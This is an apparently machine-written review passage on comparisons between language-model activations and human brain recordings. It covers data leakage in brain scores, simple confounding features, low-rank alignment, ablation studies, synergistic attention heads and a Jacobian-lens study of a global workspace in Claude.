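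The match again peaked in the middle layers, and it increased as the model received more of the preceding dialogue, up to the longest window tested, 32 seconds. It was consistently high in sensorimotor areas and the angular gyrus (towards the back of the brain) during speaking, and in auditory areas during listening. The layers that matched best also tended to have a higher intrinsic dimension, meaning that their activations varied in more independent ways.

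So brain alignment isn't limited to passive listening. However, a text model doesn't hear or speak, so its match with auditory and sensorimotor areas may partly reflect when people speak and which sounds tend to go with which words.

Studies of other languages better show what the match depends on. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) analysed fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Two of the seven models in the study, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, have the same architecture and number of weights but learned mostly from different languages. The table gives brain scores for these two and for XLM-R, which learned from many languages.

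| Model | Main training language | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | English, about 90% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese, about 55% | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | Many | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The most important comparison is between models within a column. Comparing across columns is risky because each language group was scanned at a different institution. For the same Chinese listeners, with the same noise ceiling, Baichuan scored 0.85 and LLaMA 0.50, while LLaMA scored higher for English listeners. Word timing and scan quality were the same for both models, so they can't explain the reversal. Much of the match must come from what a model has learned about a particular language.

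Guo and colleagues also report that as the grammatical distance between languages increased, scores fell more steeply in a frontal region associated with syntax than in a temporal region associated with word meaning. Because they had only three languages, they treat the effect of grammatical distance as a hypothesis to test on at least ten.

### Choosing sentences to change brain activity

An encoding model can do well on ordinary text by relying on features that merely happen to coincide with brain activity for that kind of text. A harder test is to use the model to choose unusual sentences and predict their effects in new people. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*.

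Five people first read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the response across the left-hemisphere language network to get a single number. A ridge regression on the activations of one layer of GPT2-XL predicted this number for held-out sentences with a correlation of 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

Tuckute and colleagues then used the regression to rank about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts. They picked 250 that should produce the strongest responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," and 250 that should produce the weakest, such as "We were sitting on the couch." Three new people read both sets mixed in with the original 1,000 sentences. On average, their language networks responded 85.7% more strongly to the first set than to the original sentences, and 97.5% less strongly to the second.

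The effect went in the same direction but was smaller when four more people read the sentences in blocks of one kind, with an increase of 12.9% and a decrease of 56.6%. Predictions for individual sentences were also less impressive than the group averages. In the three people who read the mixed sentences, predicted and actual responses correlated at 0.43 over all sentences and 0.30 over the original 1,000.

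In a smaller experiment with two people, Tuckute and colleagues rewrote sentences step by step to raise or lower the brain response that the regression predicted. The sentences rewritten to raise responses did so by 57%, but those rewritten to lower responses did not. Many of the rewritten sentences looked like lists of words, and the regression's training data contained no such lists.

This is the strongest interventional evidence of a link between language models and the language network, because the predictions could easily have failed. But it supports a narrower claim than a shared mechanism. The researchers controlled what people read and did not alter any part of the brain or the language model. They also predicted how strongly the language network would respond, not what it represented. The response depended mainly on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. GPT2-XL could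 carry information about both, and so pick the right sentences, even if it processed them very differently from a person.

### Who did what to whom

Ordinary sentences usually differ in both words and structure, so it is hard to tell which of the two a match between model activity and brain recordings depends on. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) separated them in *When word order matters*, an fMRI study revised in May 2026. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups, each built from a similar set of words. One group began with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added a detail or replaced a word, and others swapped roles, for example by having the director bring the equipment to the cameraman.

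Thirty people read every sentence four times. Fodor and colleagues then used RSA to compare the brain's similarities with those in several computational models. Over all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every type of model had a positive correlation with the language network, and the average of five transformers did no better than a model that ignores word order. Most of these pairs have different words, so a model can tell them apart by vocabulary alone. The results changed when the researchers looked only at the 918 pairs from within the same group:

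| Source of the similarities | What it represents | Correlation with the language network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | Words, without their order | −0.204 |
| Five transformers, averaged | Words in context | −0.045 |
| Meaning graphs | Relations between the parts of a sentence | 0.047 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | Words, separately for the doer, the action and so on | 0.070 |
| Human ratings | People's judgments of similar meaning | Close to zero |

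A negative correlation means that the pairs most similar in a model tended to produce less similar brain activity. Swapping the cameraman and the director barely changes an average of word vectors, but it does change the brain's response. The swap changed the transformers' representations more than it changed the word average, but not enough to match the brain. Fodor and colleagues had preregistered their predictions for the word average, the transformers and the role-based model, and the results agreed with them.

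The correlations are small even for the best models. People know who brought the equipment, yet their similarity ratings matched the brain data less well than the role-based model did. Fodor and colleagues suggest that this is because the raters compared many pairs of sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time. But if people who understand sentence structure can give ratings with a near-zero correlation to brain data, a slightly negative correlation doesn't show that transformers miss that structure.

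A reviewer of *When word order matters* raised two further concerns in the published reviews. The first was that one transformer did better than all the other models when the comparison included every pair. The second was that the models with explicit structure matched the visual cortex most clearly, so their advantage may have come partly from how the sentences looked on the screen.

In their reply, Fodor and colleagues argue that a transformer's overall representation of a sentence gives roles less weight than the brain does. They stress that they don't claim transformers lack information about roles. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar two sentences were, its ratings agreed closely with people's. RSA is suited to testing their claim about the overall representation because it doesn't let researchers pick out the relevant activations, but for the same reason it can't rule out a brain-like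 representation in some part of the model.

Other results suggest that transformers capture some of the structure the brain uses. Fairhall applied RSA to fMRI recordings of 64 people and found that a model's representations of whole sentences captured 20 to 25% more than its representations of the same words in scrambled order. Fodor and Wehbe (2026) analysed about 20 hours of recorded listening from three people and attributed about 60% of the explained variance to words and their senses, and 30% to syntax and roles. So on ordinary stories, a model can get much of its brain score by representing words well, and failing to distinguish the cameraman from the director might hardly lower that score.

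## Does a match with brain recordings show a shared computation?

If a language model's activations predict activity in a person's language network well, they contain at least some information that also affects the brain's response. Researchers often also infer that the model and the brain encode this information in a similar form, or that they compute it by similar steps because both have learned to predict the next word. Each of these inferences needs its own evidence. For example, a voxel may respond more to long sentences simply because they contain more words. Any model whose activations reflect sentence length would then predict that voxel's response, but so would a program that only counts words.

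The article *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* points out that predicting brain activity doesn't show that a model works like a brain, though failing to predict it does show that the model differs from the brain in some way. A model that worked just as the brain does would predict the activity.

### How neighbouring sentences leak the answer

A brain score means little if the regression can predict the test responses from similar responses in its training data. Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models using shuffled splits, which assign individual sentences to the training and test sets at random. Many test sentences therefore came from the same short passages as training sentences. This is a problem because brain responses a few seconds apart tend to be alike, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, such as slow changes in blood flow and drifts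 in attention.

Here is an invented example with one voxel and three passages. The model contains no information about language, only a label for the passage each sentence comes from. The third sentence of each passage is in the test set, so the model's best prediction for it is the average response to the other three sentences in that passage.

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 4 | Prediction for sentence 3 | Actual response to sentence 3 |
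|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Owls | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Soup | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The predictions correlate with the actual responses at 0.97. If we instead hold out the whole passage about bridges, the regression has no responses to that passage to learn from, so it can do no better than predict the average response to the other two passages. It predicts −0.14 for all four sentences, although the real responses are around 1.

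Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge from non-robust methods*, built a baseline much like this one that receives no text. It gives each sentence its own slot in a long list of numbers and spreads some of the value only to the slots of nearby sentences from the same passage. With shuffled splits, it predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL, or better, on all three of Schrimpf and colleagues' datasets.

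Two models can have equal scores but predict different parts of the brain's response. Hadidi and colleagues therefore also measured how much of GPT2-XL's success the baseline accounts for:

$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}\right) \times 100\% .$$

If GPT2-XL explains 4% of the variance, the baseline 5%, and the two together 5.8%, then GPT2-XL adds only 0.8 points to the baseline. This is a fifth of what it explains alone, so $\Omega$ is 80%. The measured values of $\Omega$ were over 80% for fMRI recordings of people reading passages, over 50% for electrode recordings of people reading sentences, and nearly 100% for fMRI recordings of people listening to stories.

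When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline's score fell to zero, as it must by design. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly higher, so the match wasn't entirely an artefact. AlKhamissi and colleagues saw a similar drop when they held out whole topics.

Several of the original conclusions didn't hold, though. Among models that take context into account, those that predicted the next word better no longer matched the brain better. GPT-style models, which read from left to right, had no consistent advantage over bidirectional models such as BERT. For the passages, the middle layers now matched best, instead of the early and late ones.

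Schrimpf and colleagues also favoured GPT-style models by using only the activations at a sentence's last token. With this method and whole passages held out for testing, GPT-style transformers significantly outperformed bidirectional ones in 51% of paired comparisons. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the activations over all the tokens, the figure was below 10%.

### What position and word counts can explain

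Holding out whole passages stops the leak, but a model can still match the brain through trivial information that carries over to new passages. Hadidi and colleagues tested a few such features, chosen to suit each dataset. For the passages, they also included static word vectors, which represent each word by the same numbers in every context.

| Recordings | Simple features | Share of GPT2-XL's success they account for | Where adding GPT2-XL improved predictions |
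|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages, fMRI | Sentence's position in the passage, number of words, static word vectors | Over 85% | About 3.4% of voxels |
| Reading sentences, electrodes | Word's position in the sentence | Over 80% | About 4.7% of electrodes |
| Listening to stories, fMRI | Time since the story began, number of words per scan | Nearly 100% | None of 60 regions |

Position and word counts alone accounted for more than 98% of an untrained GPT2-XL's score in all three datasets. Some researchers had taken the surprisingly high scores of untrained models as a sign that the transformer design itself is brain-like. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, explain how a network with random weights can contain this information. In the first layer of GPT2-XL, a standard function turns random values that average zero into values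 that average slightly above zero. Each token therefore adds a small positive amount, so when researchers sum the activations over a sentence, the total grows with its length. GPT2-XL also adds a vector for each position in the text. These vectors are random before training but the same for every passage, so sentences at the same point in different passages have similar activations.

Trained models also contain information about which sense of a word the writer meant and about sentence structure in context. Feghhi and colleagues found that, on the passages, this information explained a small additional amount of the match with brain recordings. Such a small addition is a weak basis for claims about how the brain combines words.

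The simple features may also track how the brain processes meaning. In the sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word to the last, which the scientists who collected the data attributed to the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that just counts words would predict this rise, so the rise could be attributed to word position even if building up meaning caused it. The comparison may also be unfair to large models, because a regression with 1,600 inputs and a few hundred noisy responses is prone to overfitting. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that $\Omega$ is unstable for the stories, where GPT2-XL explains almost none of the brain activity.

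### Which studies the criticism applies to

The 2025 preprint of this work had a blunter title, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. In an open review (2025), Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who uses language models to study brain recordings, calls the preprint "unequivocally correct" about the methodological mistakes but worries that readers will use it to dismiss the whole field. Nastase checked other papers and found that Caucheteux and King had held out continuous stretches of their recordings for testing, as had Goldstein and colleagues, whose 2022 paper Nastase co-wrote. Alexander Huth's group typically tests on an entirely separate story.

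Nastase admits that this was a selection of familiar papers. Hadidi and colleagues give a more systematic count in the published version of their study, where only one of 28 studies that used other datasets had shuffled splits. They also state that their results are not a blanket criticism of the field.

Nastase also objects to the recordings Schrimpf and colleagues used. Each dataset came from five to ten people, who mostly read isolated sentences or short, simple passages. A large model may have little chance to show an advantage on such material. Schrimpf and colleagues also analysed only areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. If an area responds about equally strongly to every sentence, there is little variation for a model to predict. A result that doesn't appear in these datasets may appear in others, and Nastase notes that Caucheteux and King found a link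 between next-word prediction and brain scores in about 100 people, with both fMRI and MEG. Hadidi and colleagues agree that the evidence from other datasets leans towards such a link, although Caucheteux and King also found that it can break down later in training.

Tuckute and colleagues selected separate six-word sentences to drive the language network, which avoids most of these problems. Some of the sentences produced much stronger responses than others, and neither leakage between neighbours nor word count can explain the difference.

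### Useful features instead of a shared goal

A match that survives these controls still needs an explanation. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argue against the popular idea that models match the brain because both aim to predict upcoming words. To predict text, a model has to learn many features, such as whether a word refers to something concrete or whether a clause has ended. Many brain regions respond to such features too. A model can therefore match the brain because its features are useful for almost any language task, whether or not the brain also aims to predict words.

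On this view, better predictors should often match the brain better, because they have learned better features. According to Nastase's review, Antonello and Huth found this correlation in people who each heard five hours of stories. The correlation fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right. The pattern across layers is more informative, because the match usually peaks well before the layers that determine the next token. Someone who thinks the brain and the models share a goal of prediction could reply that the brain predicts meanings rather than exact words, but that is a weaker claim than saying both aim to predict the next word.

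Researchers found that they could use a model's representation of a word to predict some of a listener's brain activity from before the word began. This seemed to be more direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. But neighbouring words in natural speech are related. When someone says "peanut butter and jelly", a representation of "jelly" also carries information about "butter", which the listener's brain may still be processing. Schönmann and colleagues argued in *eLife* in 2026 that such dependencies can explain the result. The same correlations can appear in a system that cannot predict (Neurobriefs blog, 2026).

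Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, looked for signs of particular computations in the match between models and brain recordings. They used the same recordings of *The Little Prince* as Guo and colleagues, in Mandarin, English and French, and always tested on a complete scanning run of about ten minutes. Their main model, a multilingual version of BERT, predicted activity in much the same areas in all three languages, including parts of the brain below the cortex.

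If predicting words explained the match, the brain score should change from layer to layer along with surprisal. If compressing information explained it, the score should instead follow the intrinsic dimension of the activations. Neither measure matched how the score changed across layers. In most brain regions, the scores hardly differed between layers, even though the activations changed considerably with depth. Representations of words in context did not consistently beat static word vectors, although they explained some additional variance.

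Yang and colleagues conclude that brain scores mostly reflect information about words and their meanings that the model preserves from layer to layer. The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, so part of the match probably comes from features of the text that correlate with the sound of speech.

The flat pattern across layers may not generalise. The order of layers that Raugel and colleagues found with MEG was weak in bidirectional models and depended on long context. Yang and colleagues mainly used bidirectional models and gave them single sentences of about 15 words. When they tried Mistral, a larger left-to-right model, on the English recordings, the layers differed more, though only in some regions. In the dialogues that Nakagi and colleagues studied, intrinsic dimension did track brain alignment.

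Averaging over all of a model's activations may hide differences as well. *Back to the Feature* analyzes electrode recordings from people listening to a story. With the usual methods, different brain regions appeared to match the same parts of the model. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates mixed activations into more distinct features. The features that best predicted activity in a temporal region now differed from those for a frontal region, and the predictive features also differed before and after a word began. This match is more precise than the one Yang and colleagues found, but it is still a match between features, and could occur even if the model and the brain computed those features differently.

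### A small part of the model carries the match

If a match consists of shared features, one can ask how much of the model they take up. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, measured this in three sets of recordings, two from electrodes inside the brain and one from fMRI. They first fitted an ordinary encoding model, in which $X$ contains the model's activations, $W$ the regression weights and $\hat{Y} = XW$ the predicted activity at every recording site. They then found the $k$ patterns across sites, $V_k$, that accounted for most of this predicted activity. Multiplying by the weights gives

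$$A_k = W V_k ,$$

the $k$ directions in the model's activations that produce those patterns. They discarded everything else in the activations, fitted a new regression and tested it on held-out recordings.

Between 1 and 3% of the dimensions were enough to recover the full score. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 dimensions, this would be 16 to 48. Directions chosen from one group of people also worked for a person the researchers had left out, and to some extent for other datasets. When Paris and Finn instead used the directions in which the model's activations vary most, they generally needed hundreds to do as well.

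The researchers could read the loudness of the speech, among other things, more accurately from the brain-predictive directions than from an equal number of the model's main directions. Because the models had received only a transcript, the brain-predictive directions must have carried features of the text that tend to accompany loudness, and these features helped predict listeners' brain responses. Which features of a model look brain-like also depends partly on the recording method. The linguistic features that stood out were similar in the two electrode datasets, with a correlation of 0.70, but neither dataset resembled the fMRI dataset.

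The other 97 to 99% of a model's dimensions could still resemble the brain. Paris and Finn point out that the recordings may be too coarse to contain more than a few dozen dimensions of usable signal, so even a perfect copy of the brain might match them through only a small percentage of its dimensions. But the finding limits what a high score can establish, because a model could do most of its processing in dimensions that current brain recordings provide no information about.

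Some evidence suggests a resemblance that goes beyond shared information. Rotating a model's activations mixes its units together but preserves all the information in them, and an ordinary regression can undo the rotation. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes a stricter comparison that matches each voxel with the single unit that predicts it best. In two experiments, rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052. The correlation fell in all 12 models. If the match depended only on the information, and not on how a model divides it among its units, rotation should have made no difference.

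However, the correlations are tiny, and the experiments use the same passage-reading dataset in which position and sentence length explain much of the match with brain recordings. A single unit that tracks sentence length would match many voxels, and rotation would spread its signal over the other units. One could check this by removing the effects of length and position before comparing units with voxels.

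### Models trained to mismatch the brain

Researchers can also change how well a model matches the brain and see what else changes. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) did this with BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme.

Merlin and Toneva attached two output layers to each model, one to predict text and the other to predict the brain scans. Training would normally adjust the whole network to improve both predictions, but they reversed the adjustment from the scan-predicting layer before it reached the rest of the model. That layer still learned to predict the scans as well as it could, while the rest of the model changed in ways that made the scans harder to predict. This tended to remove any information in the model's activations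 that helped to predict the scans.

For comparison, the researchers put other copies of the models through the same procedure but scrambled the order of the scans, so that they no longer corresponded to the text. They kept only the pairs in which both copies predicted text about equally well and the copy given unscrambled scans matched the brain significantly less. Then they tested both copies on more than 200 linguistic tasks, including syntax, word meaning and discourse. On average, the copies that matched the brain less did worse. The effect was significant for BERT and Llama. It narrowly missed significance for GPT-2 with *Harry Potter*, and GPT-2's results with the radio stories were inconsistent because the procedure had removed less of its brain alignment. Training models to match the brain better improved their scores relative to the scrambled-scan copies, but didn't always make them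 better than the original models.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Their experiment is better evidence than a correlation because they intervened on the model, and it makes a match based only on sentence length and position unlikely. But Antonello and Huth's explanation also predicts this result. If a brain region responds differently to nouns and verbs, removing everything in the model that helps predict the region's activity will remove information about nouns and verbs, and the model will do worse on tests of grammar. This would happen even if the brain and the model computed the distinction differently.

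The tests measured what linguistic information a small classifier could recover from each model's activations, not how well the models wrote or understood text. The mismatched models still predicted the words of held-out text about as well as the comparison models. The scrambled scans are also an imperfect control because they have no consistent relation to the text, which leaves the procedure no linguistic information to remove. A fairer comparison would remove an equal amount of linguistic information that doesn't help to predict brain recordings. If the mismatched models still did worse, the information that brains and models share would matter more than other linguistic information.

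*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) varied the training data. Three transformers had been trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences, as BERT was trained to do with text. Their brain scores for English sentences were at most 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the lowest-scoring text-trained model. This is good evidence that the transformer design and the regression don't produce a match by themselves, and that a model needs to have learned something about human language.

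If a text-trained model matches brain recordings better than a protein model, that doesn't show why. The text-trained model could have an advantage just because it represents sentences on the same topic as similar, which a protein model has no reason to do. Such a model would also benefit from any leakage between neighbouring sentences. Parra used one of the experiments that Hadidi and colleagues criticised and describes the method only as five 80/20 splits, so sentences from the same passage may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

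Parra also found that removing the vectors that give a model the order of the words lowered scores by up to 0.4, and takes this as a sign that sentence structure matters. Sentence length could contribute to the drop, because the average of these vectors over a sentence depends on the sentence's length. Feghhi and colleagues found length to be particularly important in this same experiment. Also, a model that has learned to rely on word order will probably work badly in many ways without it.

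### Does prediction amount to explanation?

Scientists who accept most of these findings still disagree about what they mean. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that the human language system may have converged on a computational strategy similar to that of language models. Older theories described language with explicit symbols and rules. A language model instead represents grammar, meaning and context in the same large set of numbers, which change with the surrounding words. Nastase and colleagues see a close parallel in how populations of neurons jointly encode information.

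The neuroscientist Elliot Murphy has defended a more distinct role for grammar. In a 2024 article, he and Oscar Woolnough argued that rapid syntactic inferences drive the language network and that its layout varies. If they are right, recordings that average over seconds could miss the most important operations, and a good match with fMRI would reveal little about them.

The studies above don't decide between these positions. A population of neurons could hold information in a distributed form and still combine words using rule-like steps. A regression on activations would find the information whether or not the neurons used such steps. For a model and the brain to share a strategy, their causal steps would also have to match, which such a regression doesn't test.

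In *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026), a reply to Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, the linguist Philip Resnik objects to treating language models as scientific models of the mind. He assesses the idea at David Marr's three levels, and considers it clearly false at the level of implementation, poorly motivated at the level of algorithms and representations, and problematic at the level of what the system computes. He sees language models as good candidates for tools. On that view, a model that predicts brain activity could help a scientist choose informative sentences for an experiment, as GPT2-XL did for Tuckute and colleagues, without explaining why the brain responds to them.

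This seems right about most brain scores, but prediction can still help with explanation. When a model correctly predicts the effect of untested sentences, the result rules out theories that imply a different effect. Researchers can then remove features from the model until its predictions fail, to find out which ones matter. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) proposes a similar approach that combines several kinds of evidence, including comparisons with trivial features and tests of how reliable the recordings are.

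Another difficulty is that neuroscientists understand the mechanisms of language much less well than those of vision, as *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) notes. They can say where the brain responds to a sentence, and increasingly when, but they have no agreed account of the steps it takes to work out who did what to whom. Until they do, researchers have no established brain mechanism for language to compare with a model's.

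## Do language models develop specialised regions or a central workspace?

Neuroscientists know much more about the brain's large-scale organisation than about how it understands a sentence, which they can't yet describe step by step. Language, demanding problems and thoughts about other people engage largely separate sets of regions. In one influential theory, a central workspace lets specialised regions share information. Researchers have looked for counterparts of these regions and the workspace in language models, where they can switch off any part and run the same input again.

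### Locating regions with a contrast

The position of the language network varies from person to person, so neuroscientists find it with a functional localiser, which compares responses to two tasks that differ mainly in the ability of interest. A person in an fMRI scanner might read sentences and then lists of made-up words. Suppose one voxel's response is 5 to sentences and 2 to made-up words, while another's is 6 to both. The second voxel responds more strongly overall, but it may only be responding to letters on the screen. The localiser selects the first voxel because subtracting one response from the other removes whatever the two tasks have in common.

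AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied this method to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2024), treating the units in each layer's output as voxels. When they ablated the units most selective for sentences, the models became much worse at language tasks, which didn't happen when they ablated random units. They also reported preliminary results for mathematical and social reasoning, using contrasts neuroscientists had designed for other brain networks.

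*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tests those two contrasts more rigorously. The social contrast compares 10 stories about a person with a false belief with 10 about a photograph that is out of date. Both involve a wrong representation of the world, but only the stories about beliefs require a reader to think about someone's mind. The mathematical contrast compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, because the brain's multiple demand network responds more strongly to harder tasks.

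They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images. In each one, they zeroed the 1% of units that the localiser ranked highest and measured the change in accuracy on problems of the matching kind. As controls, they zeroed the units with the lowest activation and randomly chosen units. Overall, zeroing the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than zeroing the controls. On one set of mathematics problems, zeroing the units with the lowest activation reduced accuracy the most. On all three tests of social reasoning, models lost more accuracy without the units from the mathematical contrast than without those from the social contrast.

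Models may still have specialised parts for mathematics or social reasoning that these contrasts missed. The arithmetic covered only addition and subtraction, and Jamaa and colleagues examined each layer's output but not the computations inside it. The ablations may also have been uneven. If a unit's activation is low because it is strongly negative, setting it to zero is a large change, which could explain why the lowest units mattered. But a localiser returns a top 1% even if the model has no specialised region, so only the ablation can show that those units do a particular job. There is such evidence for language, but the better-controlled experiment didn't find it for mathematics or social reasoning.

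Another method, frequency tagging, looks for parts that handle particular levels of syntax. People hear syllables at a steady rate, say four per second, with every two forming a phrase, every four forming a sentence, and no pauses at the boundaries. A region whose activity rises and falls once per second must therefore be tracking sentences, while a rhythm of twice per second suggests phrases. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe* (2025) applied this method to electrode recordings from human brains and to units inside language models, treating successive tokens as moments in time. The models handled different levels of syntax in similar layers, whereas the brain used distinct regions. However, a layer isn't much like a brain region, because every token passes through all the layers. Different units within one layer could still specialise in phrases or sentences.

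### Middle layers that combine information

A brain also has to combine the outputs of its specialised regions. Researchers can use information theory to look for where this happens without deciding in advance what information is being combined. The theory distinguishes redundancy, the information that either of two sources provides alone, from synergy, the information that only the two together provide. Depth perception is partly synergistic because comparing the views from both eyes gives information about distance that neither view provides alone.

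The simplest example has two inputs, each a random 0 or 1, and a target to predict from them.

| How the target relates to the inputs | Information from the first input | Information from the second | Information from both | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs are always equal, and the target equals them | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundancy |
| The inputs are independent, and the target is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergy |

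In general, the information that inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ provide about a target $Y$ has four parts,

$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S ,$$

where $R$ is redundancy, $S$ is synergy, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are what each input provides uniquely. The first input alone provides $R + U_1$ and the second $R + U_2$. In the table's second row both of these are zero, so the whole bit is synergy. Usually, though, these three equations can't determine four unknowns. Researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and their results partly depend on which one they choose.

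In earlier brain imaging research, Andrea Luppi and colleagues found mostly synergistic interactions in regions associated with complex thought, and mostly redundant ones in sensory and motor regions. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applied the same analysis to language models. The models wrote 100-token answers to prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to imagining humans who live underwater. At each token, the researchers recorded the length of the vector that each attention head produced. They then estimated how much information each pair of heads' activity contained about the pair's activity at the next token, and how much of that information was persistent synergy or redundancy.

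In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, attention heads in the middle layers interacted mostly synergistically, while those in the first and last layers interacted mostly redundantly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core. The interaction networks also resembled those in the brain. Synergistic connections formed short paths between distant heads, while redundant connections grouped heads into clusters.

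To check whether the transformer design produces this pattern without any learning, the researchers followed one model, Pythia-1B, through its training. The core was absent at the earliest steps and emerged gradually. They also found that switching off heads in order of synergy changed a model's predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems the most, followed by adding it to random heads and then to the most redundant heads. In a small mathematics model, reinforcement learning worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated the redundant half or a random half. When the model was trained on worked examples instead, the choice of heads made no such difference.

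These comparisons may show only that middle layers are important, because synergistic heads are mostly in those layers, whereas the random heads came from the whole network. A better control would use less synergistic heads from the same layers. The measure also reduces everything a head produces to a single number, and it leaves out the multilayer perceptrons, which hold much of a transformer's knowledge. A synergistic core is a likely place to look for a workspace, but finding such a core doesn't reveal what information the model shares there or what the model does with it.

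### What a workspace would have to do

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, says that specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and mostly outside awareness. A limited store holds a selection of their results and broadcasts it to all of them. When you read a menu, you don't notice how you recognise the letters, but you can say the name of a dish, compare its price with another dish's or remember that a friend is allergic to it. The theory explains access consciousness, the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. Whether it also explains why experiences feel like anything is a separate dispute.

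Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a central workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. They listed five functional properties that distinguish a workspace's contents from everything else a system represents, and tested for each one, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
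| Report: the system can put the content into words | Claude thinks of a sport, and researchers replace "Soccer" with "Rugby" in its activations | It names rugby |
| Deliberate control: the system can bring the content to mind on request | Claude works out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting | "Nine" and then "seven" appear inside the model but not in its text |
| Internal reasoning: one content leads to the next | Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and researchers replace "spider" with "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
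| Flexible use: many different processes can use the same content | Researchers replace "France" with "China" in questions about a capital, a language and a continent | The answers are right for China |
| Selectivity: routine processing doesn't need it | Researchers replace "Spanish" with "French" as Claude does various tasks with a Spanish text | Only some of the tasks are affected |

### How the Jacobian lens works

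To run these tests, the researchers needed a way to find what a possible workspace contains. They started from the property of report and searched for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

An older technique, the logit lens, converts the activations at a middle layer straight into scores for each token, as if the remaining layers added nothing. This works fairly well near the end of a model but often produces nonsense earlier, because later layers also change the format in which the model represents information. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by measuring what the later layers usually do to the activations.

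Suppose we nudge the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The final layer's activations then change slightly, at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that lists how fast each number in the final layer changes with each number at layer $\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right] .$$

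The lens then converts an activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left( W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell) \right) .$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. If we replace $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, we get the logit lens.

The average matters because a direction's effect depends on the text. In a question about legs, a direction for "spider" might make the model more likely to output "eight". Over a thousand unrelated texts, such effects mostly cancel, leaving the general tendency to output "spider".

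The method yields one direction per token at every layer. Typically, only about 25 of these directions are active above chance at once. The researchers define the J-space as all activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few such directions. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Meaningful words start to appear in it a little over a third of the way through the model. In the last few layers, it mostly contains the token the model is about to produce.

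To replace one concept with another, the researchers split an activation into the two relevant directions and a remainder:

$$h = c_1 v_{\text{Spanish}} + c_2 v_{\text{French}} + r .$$

They then swap $c_1$ and $c_2$ and leave $r$ unchanged. If $c_1$ was 3 and $c_2$ was 0.5, the new activation contains 0.5 of the "Spanish" direction and 3 of the "French" one.

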